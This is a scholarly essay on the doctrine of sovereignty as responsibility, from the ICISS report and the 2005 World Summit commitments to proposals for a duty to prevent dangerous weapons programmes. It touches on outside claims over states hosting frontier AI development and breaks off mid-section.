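# Sovereignty as Responsibility and Outside Claims over Frontier AI Development

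## What the doctrine says and where it came from

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its legal independence from other states. A sovereign government can expect outsiders not to interfere. Sovereignty as responsibility is the view that sovereignty consists partly of duties, and that a state that fails in them can lose some of its protection from interference. Diplomats and scholars developed the idea in the 1990s to deal with governments that were massacring their own people or abandoning them to war and hunger. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), made it widely known. In 2005, UN member states adopted a narrower version under the report's name, often shortened to R2P.

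Later writers extended the idea to states with dangerous weapons programmes and to the duties a state owes foreigners. A newer question is whether the doctrine gives outsiders any claim over a state where companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The writers who first developed the doctrine did not have this question in mind, but they wrote with some care about which failures weaken a state's claim to be left alone, whom those failures must harm, and what other states may do in response.

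### The rules in the UN Charter

The doctrine qualifies rules set out in Article 2 of the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, meaning that all of them have the same legal standing. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a resolution.

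Article 2(7) restrains the UN itself. States also owe one another a duty of non-intervention, which forbids them to coerce each other in matters that each has the right to decide for itself. ICISS treated this duty as the counterpart of sovereign equality, since a state that claims exclusive jurisdiction at home must respect the same claim by others. States that had just won independence from colonial rule affirmed it most emphatically. The commissioners wrote that for many of these states, sovereignty is their best and sometimes seemingly their only line of defence, as well as a recognition of their equal worth. Apart from Security Council action under Chapter VII, the commissioners found that the Charter expressly permits force across borders only under Article 51, in self-defence against armed attack. The Charter contains no explicit exception for humanitarian emergencies.

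### From Deng to Annan

Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat and legal scholar, gave the doctrine its central phrase. In *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, a Brookings Institution book on conflict management in Africa, Deng, Kimaro and colleagues (1996) argued that governments could no longer treat sovereignty as protection against interference. They called it a "charge of responsibility", for which a state answers to constituencies at home and abroad. They examined internal wars in which African governments had often taken no responsibility for their citizens' welfare or for the humanitarian consequences of the fighting. Political philosophy had long held that a government answers to its own people, and the book added accountability to outsiders.

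Three crises in the 1990s made the question urgent. In Rwanda in 1994, ICISS later wrote, the UN Secretariat and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that officials were planning genocide. UN troops were already in the country, but the Council refused to act. A year later Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of people who had sought shelter at Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area. In 1999 NATO did intervene, going to war with Yugoslavia over its government's abuses in the province of Kosovo, but it acted without the Council's approval. Critics accused it of breaking the UN Charter and worsening the suffering it meant to stop.

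UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan put the dilemma to the General Assembly in September 1999 and again in his Millennium Report the following year. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* quotes his question to those who considered humanitarian intervention an unacceptable assault on sovereignty: "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"? He asked member states to find common ground.

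Canada responded by setting up the Commission in September 2000. Its twelve members included a former president of the Philippines, a former president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a former chair of NATO's Military Committee, according to ICISS. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun co-chaired the Commission. Over a year, the Commission met more than 200 people at roundtables in twelve cities, including Beijing, Cairo, New Delhi and Washington. It presented the report to Annan in New York on 18 December 2001, according to The Japan Times (2001). All twelve members had agreed to the text, although some would have preferred broader grounds for military action and others narrower ones.

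The commissioners had largely finished their work before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in the foreword the co-chairs distinguished their subject from terrorism. They wrote that their framework is for states confronted with people at risk in another state. It does not tell a state how to respond to an attack on its own people, which Article 51 of the Charter already covers.

### What the Commission wrote

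The Commission began by replacing the "right to intervene", the focus of earlier debate, with a "responsibility to protect", which belongs first to the state whose people are in danger. The commissioners thought the older phrase drew attention to the claims of the intervening states and away from the people in danger. It also left out prevention and rebuilding, and made anyone who objected look like an enemy of humanitarianism. Another reason, according to International Crisis Group, the conflict-prevention organisation that Evans headed, was that relief organisations hated to see the word "humanitarian" attached to military activity.

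On the Commission's account this takes nothing away from sovereignty. A state that signs the Charter voluntarily accepts the responsibilities of membership, and what changes is how we should describe its position: ICISS called the change a move from "sovereignty as control to sovereignty as responsibility". Paragraph 2.15 gives the new description a threefold meaning:

- The authorities of a state are responsible for protecting the lives and safety of its citizens and for promoting their welfare.
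- They answer to those citizens at home and, through the UN, to the international community.
- The agents of the state are accountable for their actions, which includes what they fail to do as well as what they do.

An earlier passage, paragraph 1.35, divides a sovereign's responsibility in two. A state must respect the sovereignty of other states and, within its borders, the dignity and basic rights of all people. The commissioners called this "dual responsibility" an accepted part of human rights covenants and state practice, and reported that even the strongest defenders of sovereignty they consulted had never claimed that a state has unlimited power over its own people. The inward duty protects people, but the outward duty, as ICISS worded it here, is owed to other states and does not mention the individuals who live in them.

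In paragraphs 2.29 to 2.31, ICISS gives the primary responsibility to protect people to the state whose people are directly affected, both because international law assigns it that role and because it is usually best placed to understand the problem and act on it. The broader community of states has a "residual responsibility", which applies when a state is clearly unwilling or unable to meet its own responsibility, or is itself committing the crimes. Under paragraph 2.31, the residual responsibility also applies when people living outside a state "are directly threatened by actions taking place there".

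That last clause extends across borders, but the commissioners gave it little prominence. They left it out of the core principles in their synopsis, where non-intervention yields if a population is suffering serious harm from internal war, insurgency, repression or state failure. The United Nations ends its quotation just before the clause when it summarises the passage. The idea behind the clause does appear in the report's opening chapter, where the commissioners observed that fragile states, and states that harbour people dangerous to others, can put people everywhere at risk.

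Writers on sovereignty often speak of forfeiture, meaning that a state loses some of sovereignty's protections when it fails in a duty. ICISS held a limited version of this view, in which even a full military intervention temporarily suspends the exercise of sovereignty in fact, while the state keeps its sovereignty in law. Those who intervene should commit from the outset to handing the territory back.

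The Commission divided outsiders' residual responsibility, most of which does not involve fighting, into duties to prevent, react and rebuild, and ranked prevention highest. It cited an estimate by the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict that seven major interventions of the 1990s had cost about $200 billion, and that better prevention could have saved $130 billion of that. At every stage, outsiders should consider less coercive measures before more coercive ones.

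### Six tests for military action

ICISS allowed a fairly low threshold for political, economic and judicial measures but set a high one for military force, starting from the presumption that states should stay out of each other's affairs. It grouped the conditions for using force under six headings: just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects and right authority.

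Just cause requires serious and irreparable harm to human beings that is already happening or about to happen. Paragraph 4.19 recognises two forms of harm. The first is large-scale "ethnic cleansing", whether by killing, forced expulsion, terror or rape. The second is large-scale loss of life, "with genocidal intent or not", that results from deliberate state action, "state neglect or inability to act", or the collapse of a state. A government can therefore meet this test without intending any deaths. The examples in paragraph 4.20 include mass starvation after a state has collapsed and "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes", provided that the state cannot or will not cope or call for help and that significant loss of life is occurring or threatened. The Commission sees "no basic moral difference" at this threshold between a state putting people at risk and some other group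 doing so.

The wording covers loss of life "actual or apprehended", so the harm need not have begun. In paragraph 4.21 the commissioners accepted anticipatory military action where there is clear evidence that large-scale killing is likely. Otherwise, they reasoned, the world would have to wait for a genocide to start before it could stop one. They declined to put a number on "large scale". They also said that some grave wrongs, including systematic racial discrimination, the imprisonment of political opponents and the military overthrow of an elected government, do not justify using force to protect an endangered population, though sanctions might be appropriate.

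The facts in such cases are often disputed, and governments may tailor them to sway opinion abroad. ICISS would have preferred a report from an impartial body independent of governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross was the obvious candidate, but it was absolutely unwilling because its access to war zones depends on staying out of political decisions. The commissioners instead proposed relying on reports from UN agencies and other credible organisations, and on fact-finding missions sent by the Security Council or the Secretary-General. They doubted that any institution could settle the facts in every case.

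Four of the remaining tests are matters of prudence:

- Right intention requires that the main purpose be to halt or avert human suffering. Mixed motives are tolerable, but overthrowing a regime is not in itself a legitimate aim. Acting collectively, with the support of the people in danger and of the region, helps to show good faith.
- Last resort requires that outsiders have explored every peaceful avenue. They need not have tried each one, as long as they have reasonable grounds for believing that it would have failed.
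- Proportional means limits the scale, duration and intensity of the operation to the minimum that protection requires.
- Reasonable prospects requires a fair chance of success, and consequences no worse than those of doing nothing.

The Commission concluded that the test of reasonable prospects would probably rule out military action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, even if every other condition were met, because a major war would almost certainly follow. The same applies to other major powers. The Commission acknowledged the double standard but replied that being unable to intervene in every justified case is no reason never to intervene. It added that other kinds of pressure, including sanctions, can still be used against major powers.

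The principle of right authority determines who may decide on an intervention. The commissioners saw no better body than the Security Council and wanted anyone proposing an intervention to ask for its authorisation first. They also asked the permanent members not to veto action that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council refused or delayed, the General Assembly could take the matter up in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The Commission did not endorse intervention outside these channels, but it warned the Council that concerned states might act anyway in a case that shocked the conscience.

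### What governments accepted in 2005

The Commission was independent, and its report was not binding. ICISS judged it too early to claim that a new rule of customary law, the law that grows out of states' settled practice, already permitted such interventions. The idea reached governments through a UN panel on threats to security and then through Annan. According to ICISS's website, he urged heads of state in March 2005 to embrace it as a basis for collective action against genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They did so at the World Summit that September, and added war crimes to the list.

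The result is in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the summit's Outcome Document. In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its populations from four crimes and to prevent those crimes, including their incitement. In paragraph 139, the international community takes on a responsibility to help protect people from the same crimes by diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. Governments also declare themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, where peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations.

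So the core survived: the state's primary duty, and a supporting role for everyone else. Much of the rest did not.

| Point | ICISS, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that can lead to collective force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including loss of life through state neglect or natural catastrophe | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
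| Failure that brings others in | The state is unwilling or unable to protect, or is itself the perpetrator | National authorities manifestly fail to protect, and peaceful means are inadequate |
| People outside the state | Residual responsibility covers direct threats to them | No provision |
| Who may authorise force | The Security Council first, with the General Assembly and regional bodies as fallbacks | The Security Council |
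| Tests of prudence | Right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects | No full list; force only if peaceful means are inadequate |
| Veto | Permanent members should hold back where their vital interests are not at stake | No provision |

The first row matters a good deal here because a flood or an epidemic that a government negligently lets run its course could meet the Commission's test of just cause. It falls outside the 2005 text unless the government's conduct also amounts to one of the four crimes. Some of the doctrine's supporters wanted to keep it that way. International Crisis Group published a strong warning against even suggesting an extension to environmental emergencies, on the ground that a wider doctrine would be less attractive in principle and harder to put into practice.

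Leaders approved the Outcome Document by consensus on the summit's last night, although representatives of Venezuela, Cuba and Belarus objected to how the final text was produced (RFE/RL, 2005). The same negotiations failed to produce a common approach to the spread of nuclear weapons. The United Nations describes the two paragraphs as a political commitment based on states' existing legal obligations, such as the duties to prevent and punish genocide.

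Governments still use the doctrine's language. *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2025) lists 45 resolutions. In the most recent, from December 2025, the Assembly recalled North Korea's responsibility to protect its population from crimes against humanity. Six months earlier, the UN Secretary-General marked twenty years of the pledge by telling member states that responses were often late, inconsistent or "undermined by double standards" (Global Issues, *Responsibility to Protect*, 2025).

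### Five levels of outside claim

The argument over the doctrine is mostly about force, which is only the most drastic demand outsiders might make. An outside claim is any demand by other states, peoples or international bodies about how a state conducts or permits an activity. Such claims fall into five levels, most of which have some counterpart in the measures ICISS proposed.

1. Information. Outsiders ask a state to disclose what it is doing or allowing, and what dangers it knows of. The Commission wanted member states to report regularly to the Secretary-General on their means of preventing conflict.
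2. A hearing. People whom a decision may affect ask to put their case before the state decides, and ask it to take their interests into account. The decision stays with the state. The Commission's proposals for dialogue and mediation come nearest to this, though their purpose was to settle conflicts.
3. Safeguards with inspection. The state accepts particular limits or precautions and lets outsiders check that it is keeping to them. The Commission suggested monitors to observe compliance with human rights standards, and its preventive measures included support for arms control and non-proliferation regimes.
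4. Economic pressure. Other states withhold trade, finance, technology or aid until the state changes course. The commissioners thought blanket sanctions discredited, because civilians bear most of the hardship, and preferred measures aimed at leaders, their assets and their sources of income.
5. Force. Outsiders use or threaten military action, and the six tests apply.

The first three levels generally need the state's cooperation, while outsiders can apply economic pressure and force against its will. ICISS also distinguished sanctions, which limit a state's dealings with the rest of the world but leave it physically able to act within its borders, from military intervention, which displaces its authority on its own territory. Because the Commission set a lower threshold for measures short of force, a failure that falls far short of just cause for an invasion may still support a claim at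 an earlier level.

### Frontier AI and the states that host it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs, whereas a chess engine only plays chess. Building a frontier system takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to run them and scarce expertise, and few companies can afford all of that. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their main competitors are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Google's research laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Private companies do most of the work, so host governments usually permit, regulate or encourage it. The United States, China and the United Kingdom are all permanent members of the Security Council, so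 each can veto the collective action that the 2005 text provides for.

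## The view that a dangerous weapons programme can cost a state its protection

ICISS wrote its tests for cases where a government's own people were in danger, and left attacks on other countries to the law of self-defence. Thirteen months after the report came out, a senior American official argued that a state owes duties both to its citizens and to other states, and can forfeit its protection from intervention by failing in either. He counted the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as a failure towards other states. Two months later the United States invaded Iraq over such weapons, and the war became the main test of the argument.

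### Haass on what a state can forfeit

The official was Richard Haass, who headed the State Department's office for long-term strategy. In *Sovereignty*, a speech at Georgetown University, Haass (2003) described four pressures on sovereignty. Three involve no penalty: some states are too weak to govern their territory, globalisation makes every border harder to police, and governments give up some freedom of action to join bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The fourth is forfeiture. Haass saw an emerging global consensus that sovereignty is "not a blank check" and depends on each state meeting certain basic obligations. A regime that fails to meet them risks losing its sovereign privileges, including, in extreme cases, its immunity from armed intervention.

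He named three such failures:

- A state commits genocide or crimes against humanity on its territory, or fails to prevent them.
- A state supports or harbours international terrorists, or cannot control those who operate from its territory.
- A regime with a history of aggression and support for terrorism pursues WMD.

The degree of fault needed for a state to lose its protection depends on the threat. Where the problem is atrocities or terrorists, a government can lose protection through weakness alone. For weapons, Haass required both deliberate pursuit and a bad record, so a programme was not enough by itself. His general principle was wider than his examples, though, and covers states that commit, permit or threaten intolerable acts against other nations.

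A regime that fails in the third way exposes itself to "anticipatory action to destroy this developing capability". International lawyers usually accept pre-emption, which means striking first against an imminent attack, but doubt the legality of prevention, which means striking at a capability that is still developing. Haass thought the distinction was breaking down. Secretive regimes make it hard to tell what weapons they have or when they might attack. Their intentions are also hard to read, so outsiders must judge them by past behaviour. And with catastrophic weapons, underestimating a threat could do enormous harm. Haass resolved this uncertainty in favour of acting early, and did not discuss the harm that overestimating a threat could do.

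He said, however, that the bar to armed intervention must be high and that there should be a general presumption in favour of respecting sovereignty, because routine intervention with modern weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe". He did not say who should decide whether a weapons programme had met his standard. On terrorism, he said the United States would act with partners if it could and alone if it had to. By the end of the speech he was also more cautious about the consensus, conceding that the world was still working towards agreement on what sovereigns owe and what should happen when they refuse. He later developed the outward duty under the name "sovereign obligation".

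### Feinstein and Slaughter's duty to prevent

A year later Lee Feinstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a dean at Princeton, gave the view its fullest statement in *A Duty to Prevent* (2004). American troops were by then occupying Iraq largely without help, and they wanted an alternative to the Bush administration's doctrine of striking first on its own judgement. Feinstein and Slaughter proposed a collective duty to stop governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring or using WMD. They thought the biggest problem with the Bush strategy might be that it did not go far enough.

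They built the duty by analogy with ICISS, and thought the UN Charter's rules on force were as inadequate for WMD as for the humanitarian disasters of the 1990s. They wrote that an unchecked government with such weapons could commit mass murder, and that the loss of life is the same whether a ruler executes people over years or vaporises them in an instant, so a similar duty should apply. The analogy leaves out that in the ICISS cases people are already dying, or clear evidence shows that they soon will, whereas a weapons programme creates a chance of mass killing that may be large or small.

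Feinstein and Slaughter thought the size of that chance depends on who holds the weapons, so they looked at rulers. In an open society, opponents at home and abroad can scrutinise and resist the government, and political change can lead it to give up its nuclear ambitions, as Argentina and Brazil did in the 1990s. In a closed society, outsiders may discover the danger too late, and nobody inside can stop a ruler who turns aggressive or irrational. They proposed to identify dangerous regimes by criteria the UN already uses, such as the rule of law, freedom of expression and the right to organise, and denied that they were sorting good governments from bad ones or democracies from the rest. They also cited South Africa as a state that disarmed, but it built its bombs under a government that denied most of its people the vote, so it is a better example of political change ending a programme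 than of internal checks preventing one.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, makes no such distinctions. Feinstein and Slaughter complained that it treats North Korea "as if it were Norway". Other parties can act against a state only once clear evidence of a breach emerges, and by then it may be too late. The two writers compared a better system to gun control, which restricts the most dangerous weapons for everyone and adds stricter controls on people with criminal records.

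The main legal effect of the duty to prevent would be to shift the burden of proof. Feinstein and Slaughter accepted that the Security Council could already declare an unchecked government's weapons programme a threat to the peace. At the time, though, governments that suspected a programme had to show that it existed. Under the duty, the suspected government would have to dispel the suspicion, and the presumption would favour early action. Feinstein and Slaughter did not say what evidence would clear a government.

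Most of their measures stop short of force, and some are inducements. A state that wants weapons for deterrence might accept security guarantees instead, and one that sells missile technology for hard currency might accept aid or trade. Outsiders could also bar a suspect government from civilian nuclear programmes, cut off its finances, intercept its shipments, indict its leaders for crimes against humanity or support nonviolent movements for democracy. Intrusive inspections, backed by the threat of force, would check that the government kept its promises. Any use of force would have to meet the Commission's tests of last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects.

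They wanted the Security Council to decide whether to use force if it could. If the Council were paralysed, authority would pass to the regional organisation most affected by the danger, and then to another regional organisation, such as NATO, with enough members for serious deliberation. They thought states should consider acting in a coalition or alone only after trying these options in good faith.

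The duty would not apply to every closed society with a weapons programme. Feinstein and Slaughter included North Korea under Kim Jong Il but left out China, and said they would have left it out even under Mao. Mao was an absolute ruler who acquired nuclear weapons, so he fits their description of the danger as well as anyone. They made the exception because they thought the duty should apply only where it can do some good. In a shorter version of the article, also called *A Duty to Prevent*, they added that prevention is easier in a small country than in a major power, and that although consistency is desirable, "the best cannot be the enemy of the good". ICISS had exempted major powers only from military force, whereas Feinstein and Slaughter excluded China from the new duty altogether and left it under the existing treaties. That precedent would matter for frontier AI, because most of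 it comes from two major powers.

### Terrorism, nuclear material and wider dangers

In *Defining Down Sovereignty*, the American sociologist Amitai Etzioni (2016) also proposed that states accept a responsibility to prevent international terrorism. This resembles the duty to prevent, but it does not cover weapons programmes. He asked readers to imagine a country's soldiers crossing a border and attacking civilians. Few people would say that sovereignty protected those soldiers from a counterattack at home, and he saw no reason why they should gain protection by taking off their uniforms.

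In Etzioni's scheme, a state forfeits its protection by degrees. The weaker the evidence that a government controls the attackers, the more warning it should receive and the more limited the strikes should be. A government that cannot control part of its territory loses its claim to that part only. He acknowledged that current international law does not take this position. He also opposed using force to change a regime, partly because Russia and China had come to accept humanitarian intervention on the understanding that it would not be used for other purposes. His proposal has a firmer starting point than the duty to prevent, because foreigners have already been attacked and nobody has to estimate what a ruler might do with a weapon.

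In *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Etzioni called for "deproliferation", the removal of nuclear arms and materials, by force if necessary, from states that the international community judges too unstable or unreliable to hold them. He worried mainly about terrorists. He argued that hostile governments are few, well known and can usually be deterred, but that a group with enough highly enriched uranium could build a bomb and would not fear retaliation. If he is right, the security of a country's stockpile matters more than whether its ruler faces opposition, and a weak but open state could be more dangerous than a closed one that guards its material well.

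Ivo Daalder, a Brookings Institution scholar and former Clinton administration official, extended the duty furthest. Daalder (2007) argued in *Beyond Preemption* that states have a responsibility to prevent developments on their territory that threaten the security of others. His examples included acquiring WMD, failing to secure dangerous materials against theft, harbouring terrorists, letting dangerous diseases spread and destroying rain forests. On his account, the duty applies to every type of government, and a state can breach it by omission. If a state fails, the responsibility passes to the international community, as it does when a state fails to protect its own people. Daalder thought that early force would sometimes be necessary and that a coalition of democracies should decide if the UN and regional bodies could not agree.

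### Evans's reply

Gareth Evans, the co-chair of ICISS, answered Feinstein and Slaughter in April 2004 at a meeting of the American Society of International Law. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) agreed with them that the NPT lets a state develop the crucial capacity to make nuclear weapons and then leave the treaty without effective penalty. He also agreed that outsiders should address states' reasons for wanting such weapons and use force only as a last resort. But he had five objections to the duty they proposed.

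He objected to judging regimes rather than their conduct, arguing that the rule of law is at risk when the focus is on "what people are rather than what they do". This is partly unfair, since Feinstein and Slaughter's duty applies only to governments that both seek WMD and lack internal checks. But two governments that take the same steps towards a bomb would still face different rules if only one had internal checks. The comparison with gun control does not justify that difference, because a criminal record is a record of conduct, usually established by a court. The comparison would support a rule based on past aggression, which is closer to what Haass proposed.

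Evans also thought the bar for action was too low. He quoted Feinstein and Slaughter as saying that Saddam Hussein "posed a threat warranting intervention" simply because of his absolute power, past behaviour and expressed intentions. In their article, that sentence describes an argument that existing law did not allow the United States to make. Feinstein and Slaughter plainly wished that the argument had been available, but they went on to recommend inspections and prosecution. Evans's objection does hold against what they wrote about force, where he concluded that "all bets seem to be off" once gentler measures had run their course. They adopted most of the Commission's tests of prudence but no equivalent of just cause, and they never said how advanced a programme must be, or how likely its use, before military action becomes an option.

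On authority, Evans accused Feinstein and Slaughter of moving too quickly past the Security Council. He accepted a role for regional organisations, provided that they had the Council's support, "even if only after the event". The two sides were closer than this suggests, because Feinstein and Slaughter also preferred to go through the Council, and ICISS had also provided fallbacks. But ICISS limited a regional organisation to its own area, while Feinstein and Slaughter would let NATO act elsewhere and, as a last resort, let a single state act alone. Evans was surely right that most other countries would find the NATO option rather less attractive.

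He thought the most serious objection was that the new duty could damage the original doctrine. The responsibility to protect fills a gap in the Charter, which bans intervention in domestic affairs and offers little to counter that ban except what Evans called "desultory references to human rights". There is no such gap when a government threatens other countries. States may already defend themselves, and the Council can act under Chapter VII before anyone attacks, though lawyers may argue about how far these rules extend.

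Evans has the stronger legal argument. Feinstein and Slaughter had already conceded that nothing prevents the Security Council from acting against a dangerous weapons programme. Eight months after Evans's speech, a UN panel on which he sat reached the same conclusion. Daalder reports that the panel held that the Council can authorise force even against a distant threat if there is good evidence for it. The panel denied that right to states acting alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Evans somewhat overstated the contrast with humanitarian intervention, since the Council had already authorised interventions in Somalia and Haiti.

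Feinstein and Slaughter could reply that the real problem is the Council's frequent failure to use the powers it has. Daalder points out, for example, that the Council would not take up North Korea's breaches of the NPT until the country had tested a nuclear device. But declaring a duty would probably not help. Governments accepted a responsibility to protect in 2005, and a year later they still could not agree on how to stop the killing in Darfur.

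Evans feared that the responsibility to protect would be "strangled at birth" if people came to see the two principles as a pair. Governments endorsed the responsibility to protect the following year, but limited it to four crimes, and the same negotiations produced no common approach to nuclear weapons. This fits his view that only a narrow doctrine could win general support, but does not prove it. Etzioni later wrote that using the doctrine to justify the invasion of Iraq had weakened support for it.

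Evans's own Commission had given outsiders a residual responsibility when actions inside a state directly threaten people outside it. Evans did not mention this clause, and Feinstein and Slaughter overlooked it. The clause is a better basis for a state's duty to people beyond its borders than their comparison between executions and nuclear attack.

Instead of the duty to prevent, Evans wanted stricter rules for every country: closer regulation of nuclear fuel production, stronger export controls, a ban on "painless withdrawal" from the NPT and a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. States with nuclear weapons would have to disarm more seriously and stop applying double standards. He was less clear about what should happen if a determined government broke the stricter rules too. Feinstein and Slaughter were right that this is the hard case, but rules that apply to every country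 can still be enforced against the few that break them.

### Iraq as the test case

Finally, Evans objected that Feinstein and Slaughter asked for too little proof. He insisted that the threat be real before outsiders respond, though not that an attack be imminent. The less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence, he argued, the more multilateral support any coercion needs, as Iraq had just shown.

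The Bush administration publicly justified the invasion of Iraq by the need to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring WMD, according to The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005). But according to Feinstein and Slaughter, existing law required the administration to argue that Iraq already held such weapons in breach of Security Council resolutions.

Searchers found no weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in Iraq. When Feinstein and Slaughter wrote, American forces seemed to be finding evidence that Iraq had the intention and capacity to build WMD, "but no existing stocks". Edward Mortimer, Kofi Annan's director of communications, spoke on a public panel whose transcript Brookings published as *International Perspectives on the Use of Force and Legitimacy* (2006). He called Iraq a very unfortunate case for trying out a doctrine of prevention, because the threat was so latent that searchers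 could not find it even after scouring the whole country. Evans went further than Feinstein and Slaughter and said that credible evidence of both capacity and intent had been lacking. This difference matters because the duty Feinstein and Slaughter propose would apply when an unchecked ruler has both.

Feinstein and Slaughter thought the duty to prevent would have changed the debate over Iraq. They imagined that in March 2003 the United States and Britain had accepted a proposal from France, Germany and Russia to send inspectors throughout Iraq instead of attacking. The inspectors would presumably have found no weapons, raising the question of whether they should then go home and leave the regime intact. Under the duty to prevent, the Council could have singled Iraq out from the beginning because of its ruler and his ambitions. It could have sent in large numbers of inspectors while seeking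 to prosecute Saddam for the crimes against humanity he committed in the 1980s.

Very little of this needed a new duty. The Council had already put Iraq under special restrictions because of its earlier nuclear programme and its use of chemical weapons, and had unanimously revived inspections in Resolution 1441. The crimes in the proposed prosecution could be charged without a new rule about weapons. Slaughter and Feinstein even argued that without a decade of special treatment, Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by 2003. If so, the existing rules had worked, at least while the Council supported them.

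The shifted burden of proof would have made a difference, probably for the worse. Iraq would have had to prove that it had no weapons and no plan to build them. Inspectors can do much to establish whether a state has weapons, but they cannot establish what an absolute ruler intends, so a government without weapons could have remained under suspicion for as long as its ruler lived. The old burden at least gave outsiders a factual claim they could check and find false. Iraq was not the only such error. Feinstein and Slaughter themselves mention the 1998 American strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, where evidence of chemical weapons work "remains thin".

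A duty to open facilities to inspection is easier to defend. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Haass cited in his speech, is a good example. It requires every party to admit inspectors to its military installations and chemical plants. The United States accepted this because it gained more from inspections of other states than it lost by admitting inspectors. Such a rule also makes states account for their actions, but it applies equally to all of them, whatever anyone thinks of their rulers.

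### What the Brookings consultations found

The Brookings Institution spent three years looking for the growing consensus that Haass had described. Starting in 2003, Daalder and James Steinberg, who had been President Clinton's deputy national security adviser, held workshops with officials, scholars and military and legal experts from Europe, Russia, China, Latin America, South Asia, the Middle East and Africa. They asked when states might use force against terrorism, humanitarian abuses and WMD, and who should authorise it.

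Participants agreed more about atrocities than about weapons. In Daalder's account, Europeans, Africans and Americans supported force to prevent or end widespread humanitarian abuses, while Mexicans, South Asians and Russians regarded the responsibility to protect as unwarranted interference. Even Americans and Europeans did not agree about proliferation, and discussions of the dire consequences of a nuclear Iran produced no agreement on the need for pre-emptive action. Daalder attributed this largely to Iraq, and wondered whether opinion would have differed if the invaders had found weapons there.

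Steinberg gave a more optimistic account at the Brookings Institution's panel in October 2006. He described broad acceptance, with the Mexicans as the main exception, that sovereignty is conditional in extreme humanitarian crises, and said this made it possible to ask whether it might also be conditional on security grounds. Many participants accepted preventive force in principle, but most found the drawbacks almost insurmountable when they discussed actual cases, such as Iran's nuclear programme. The consultations don't represent world opinion, because the participants spoke for themselves rather than their governments and the organisers had their own views. But Daalder and Steinberg both favoured wider rules for preventive force, which makes their report of so much resistance more credible.

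The discussions also bear on whether to judge states by their regimes or their conduct. Chinese participants cared less about whether a country acquired weapons than about whether its past behaviour suggested that it might use them. Steinberg thought clear rules made agreement easier to reach and judgements about a regime's character made it harder. He said President Bush had muddied the debate over Iran by placing the country in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and North Korea, a list of enemies that other governments did not share.

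François Heisbourg, a French strategist on the same panel, was more sceptical of rules. He argued that North Korea had followed the NPT's own procedure when it withdrew after an American threat, and that other states worried about it because it was dangerous, whatever the treaty allowed. He also warned that threatening to remove dangerous regimes, even for humanitarian purposes, would give North Korea one more reason to acquire the nuclear deterrent that Saddam Hussein never had. Steinberg replied that some lawyers deny that a state can leave the treaty while in breach of it. He wanted clearer consequences when the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found a violation, so that governments could respond to Iran without first agreeing on whether it was a rogue state.

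## The view that sovereigns owe foreigners consideration and a hearing

Evans wanted rules on dangerous weapons that bind every state, whatever its government. Other writers have taken a similar approach to a much wider range of harms. They hold that every state owes something to those its decisions affect abroad, but they do not generally call for intervention when a state neglects this duty. They disagree about whether states owe the duty to other governments or to individuals, and about how much it can require states to give up.

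### Duties to other states

In December 2004 the UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, on which Evans sat, wrote in paragraph 29 of its report that sovereignty now obliges a state both to protect the welfare of its own people and to meet its obligations to the wider international community. Some states, it added, will be unable or unwilling to protect their people or to avoid harming their neighbours. The panel said the international community should then take on part of the responsibility, within the UN Charter, by helping the state build its capacity or by supplying the missing protection. ICISS had said something similar about threats to people outside a state, but only in the clause that it left out of its synopsis.

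Bruce Jones, Carlos Pascual and Stephen Stedman, who had directed the panel's research, turned the idea into a programme for American foreign policy in *Power and Responsibility* (Brookings, 2009). Its opening chapter, *Sovereignty's Last Best Chance*, defines "responsible sovereignty" as the principle that sovereignty entails duties to a state's own citizens and to other sovereign states. They took the idea from Deng and extended it to everything a state does that has effects beyond its borders.

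Their argument begins with self-interest. No state acting alone can protect its people from a pandemic, a smuggled bomb or a changing climate, so a government that takes its duty to them seriously has to make and keep agreements with other states. Powerful states also have a "responsibility to build", which means helping weaker states become able to meet their obligations.

Jones, Pascual and Stedman expected foreign readers to suspect that the United States would decide what counts as responsible. Writing in 2008, they thought the Bush administration had made the country a "self-appointed sheriff and judge". They answered that states must negotiate the standards. For familiar problems, they relied on treaties that the United States and others had already accepted. For new ones, they only suggested where negotiations might lead. They also wanted to include undemocratic governments, because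 democracies could not deal with climate change without China or with nuclear weapons without Russia.

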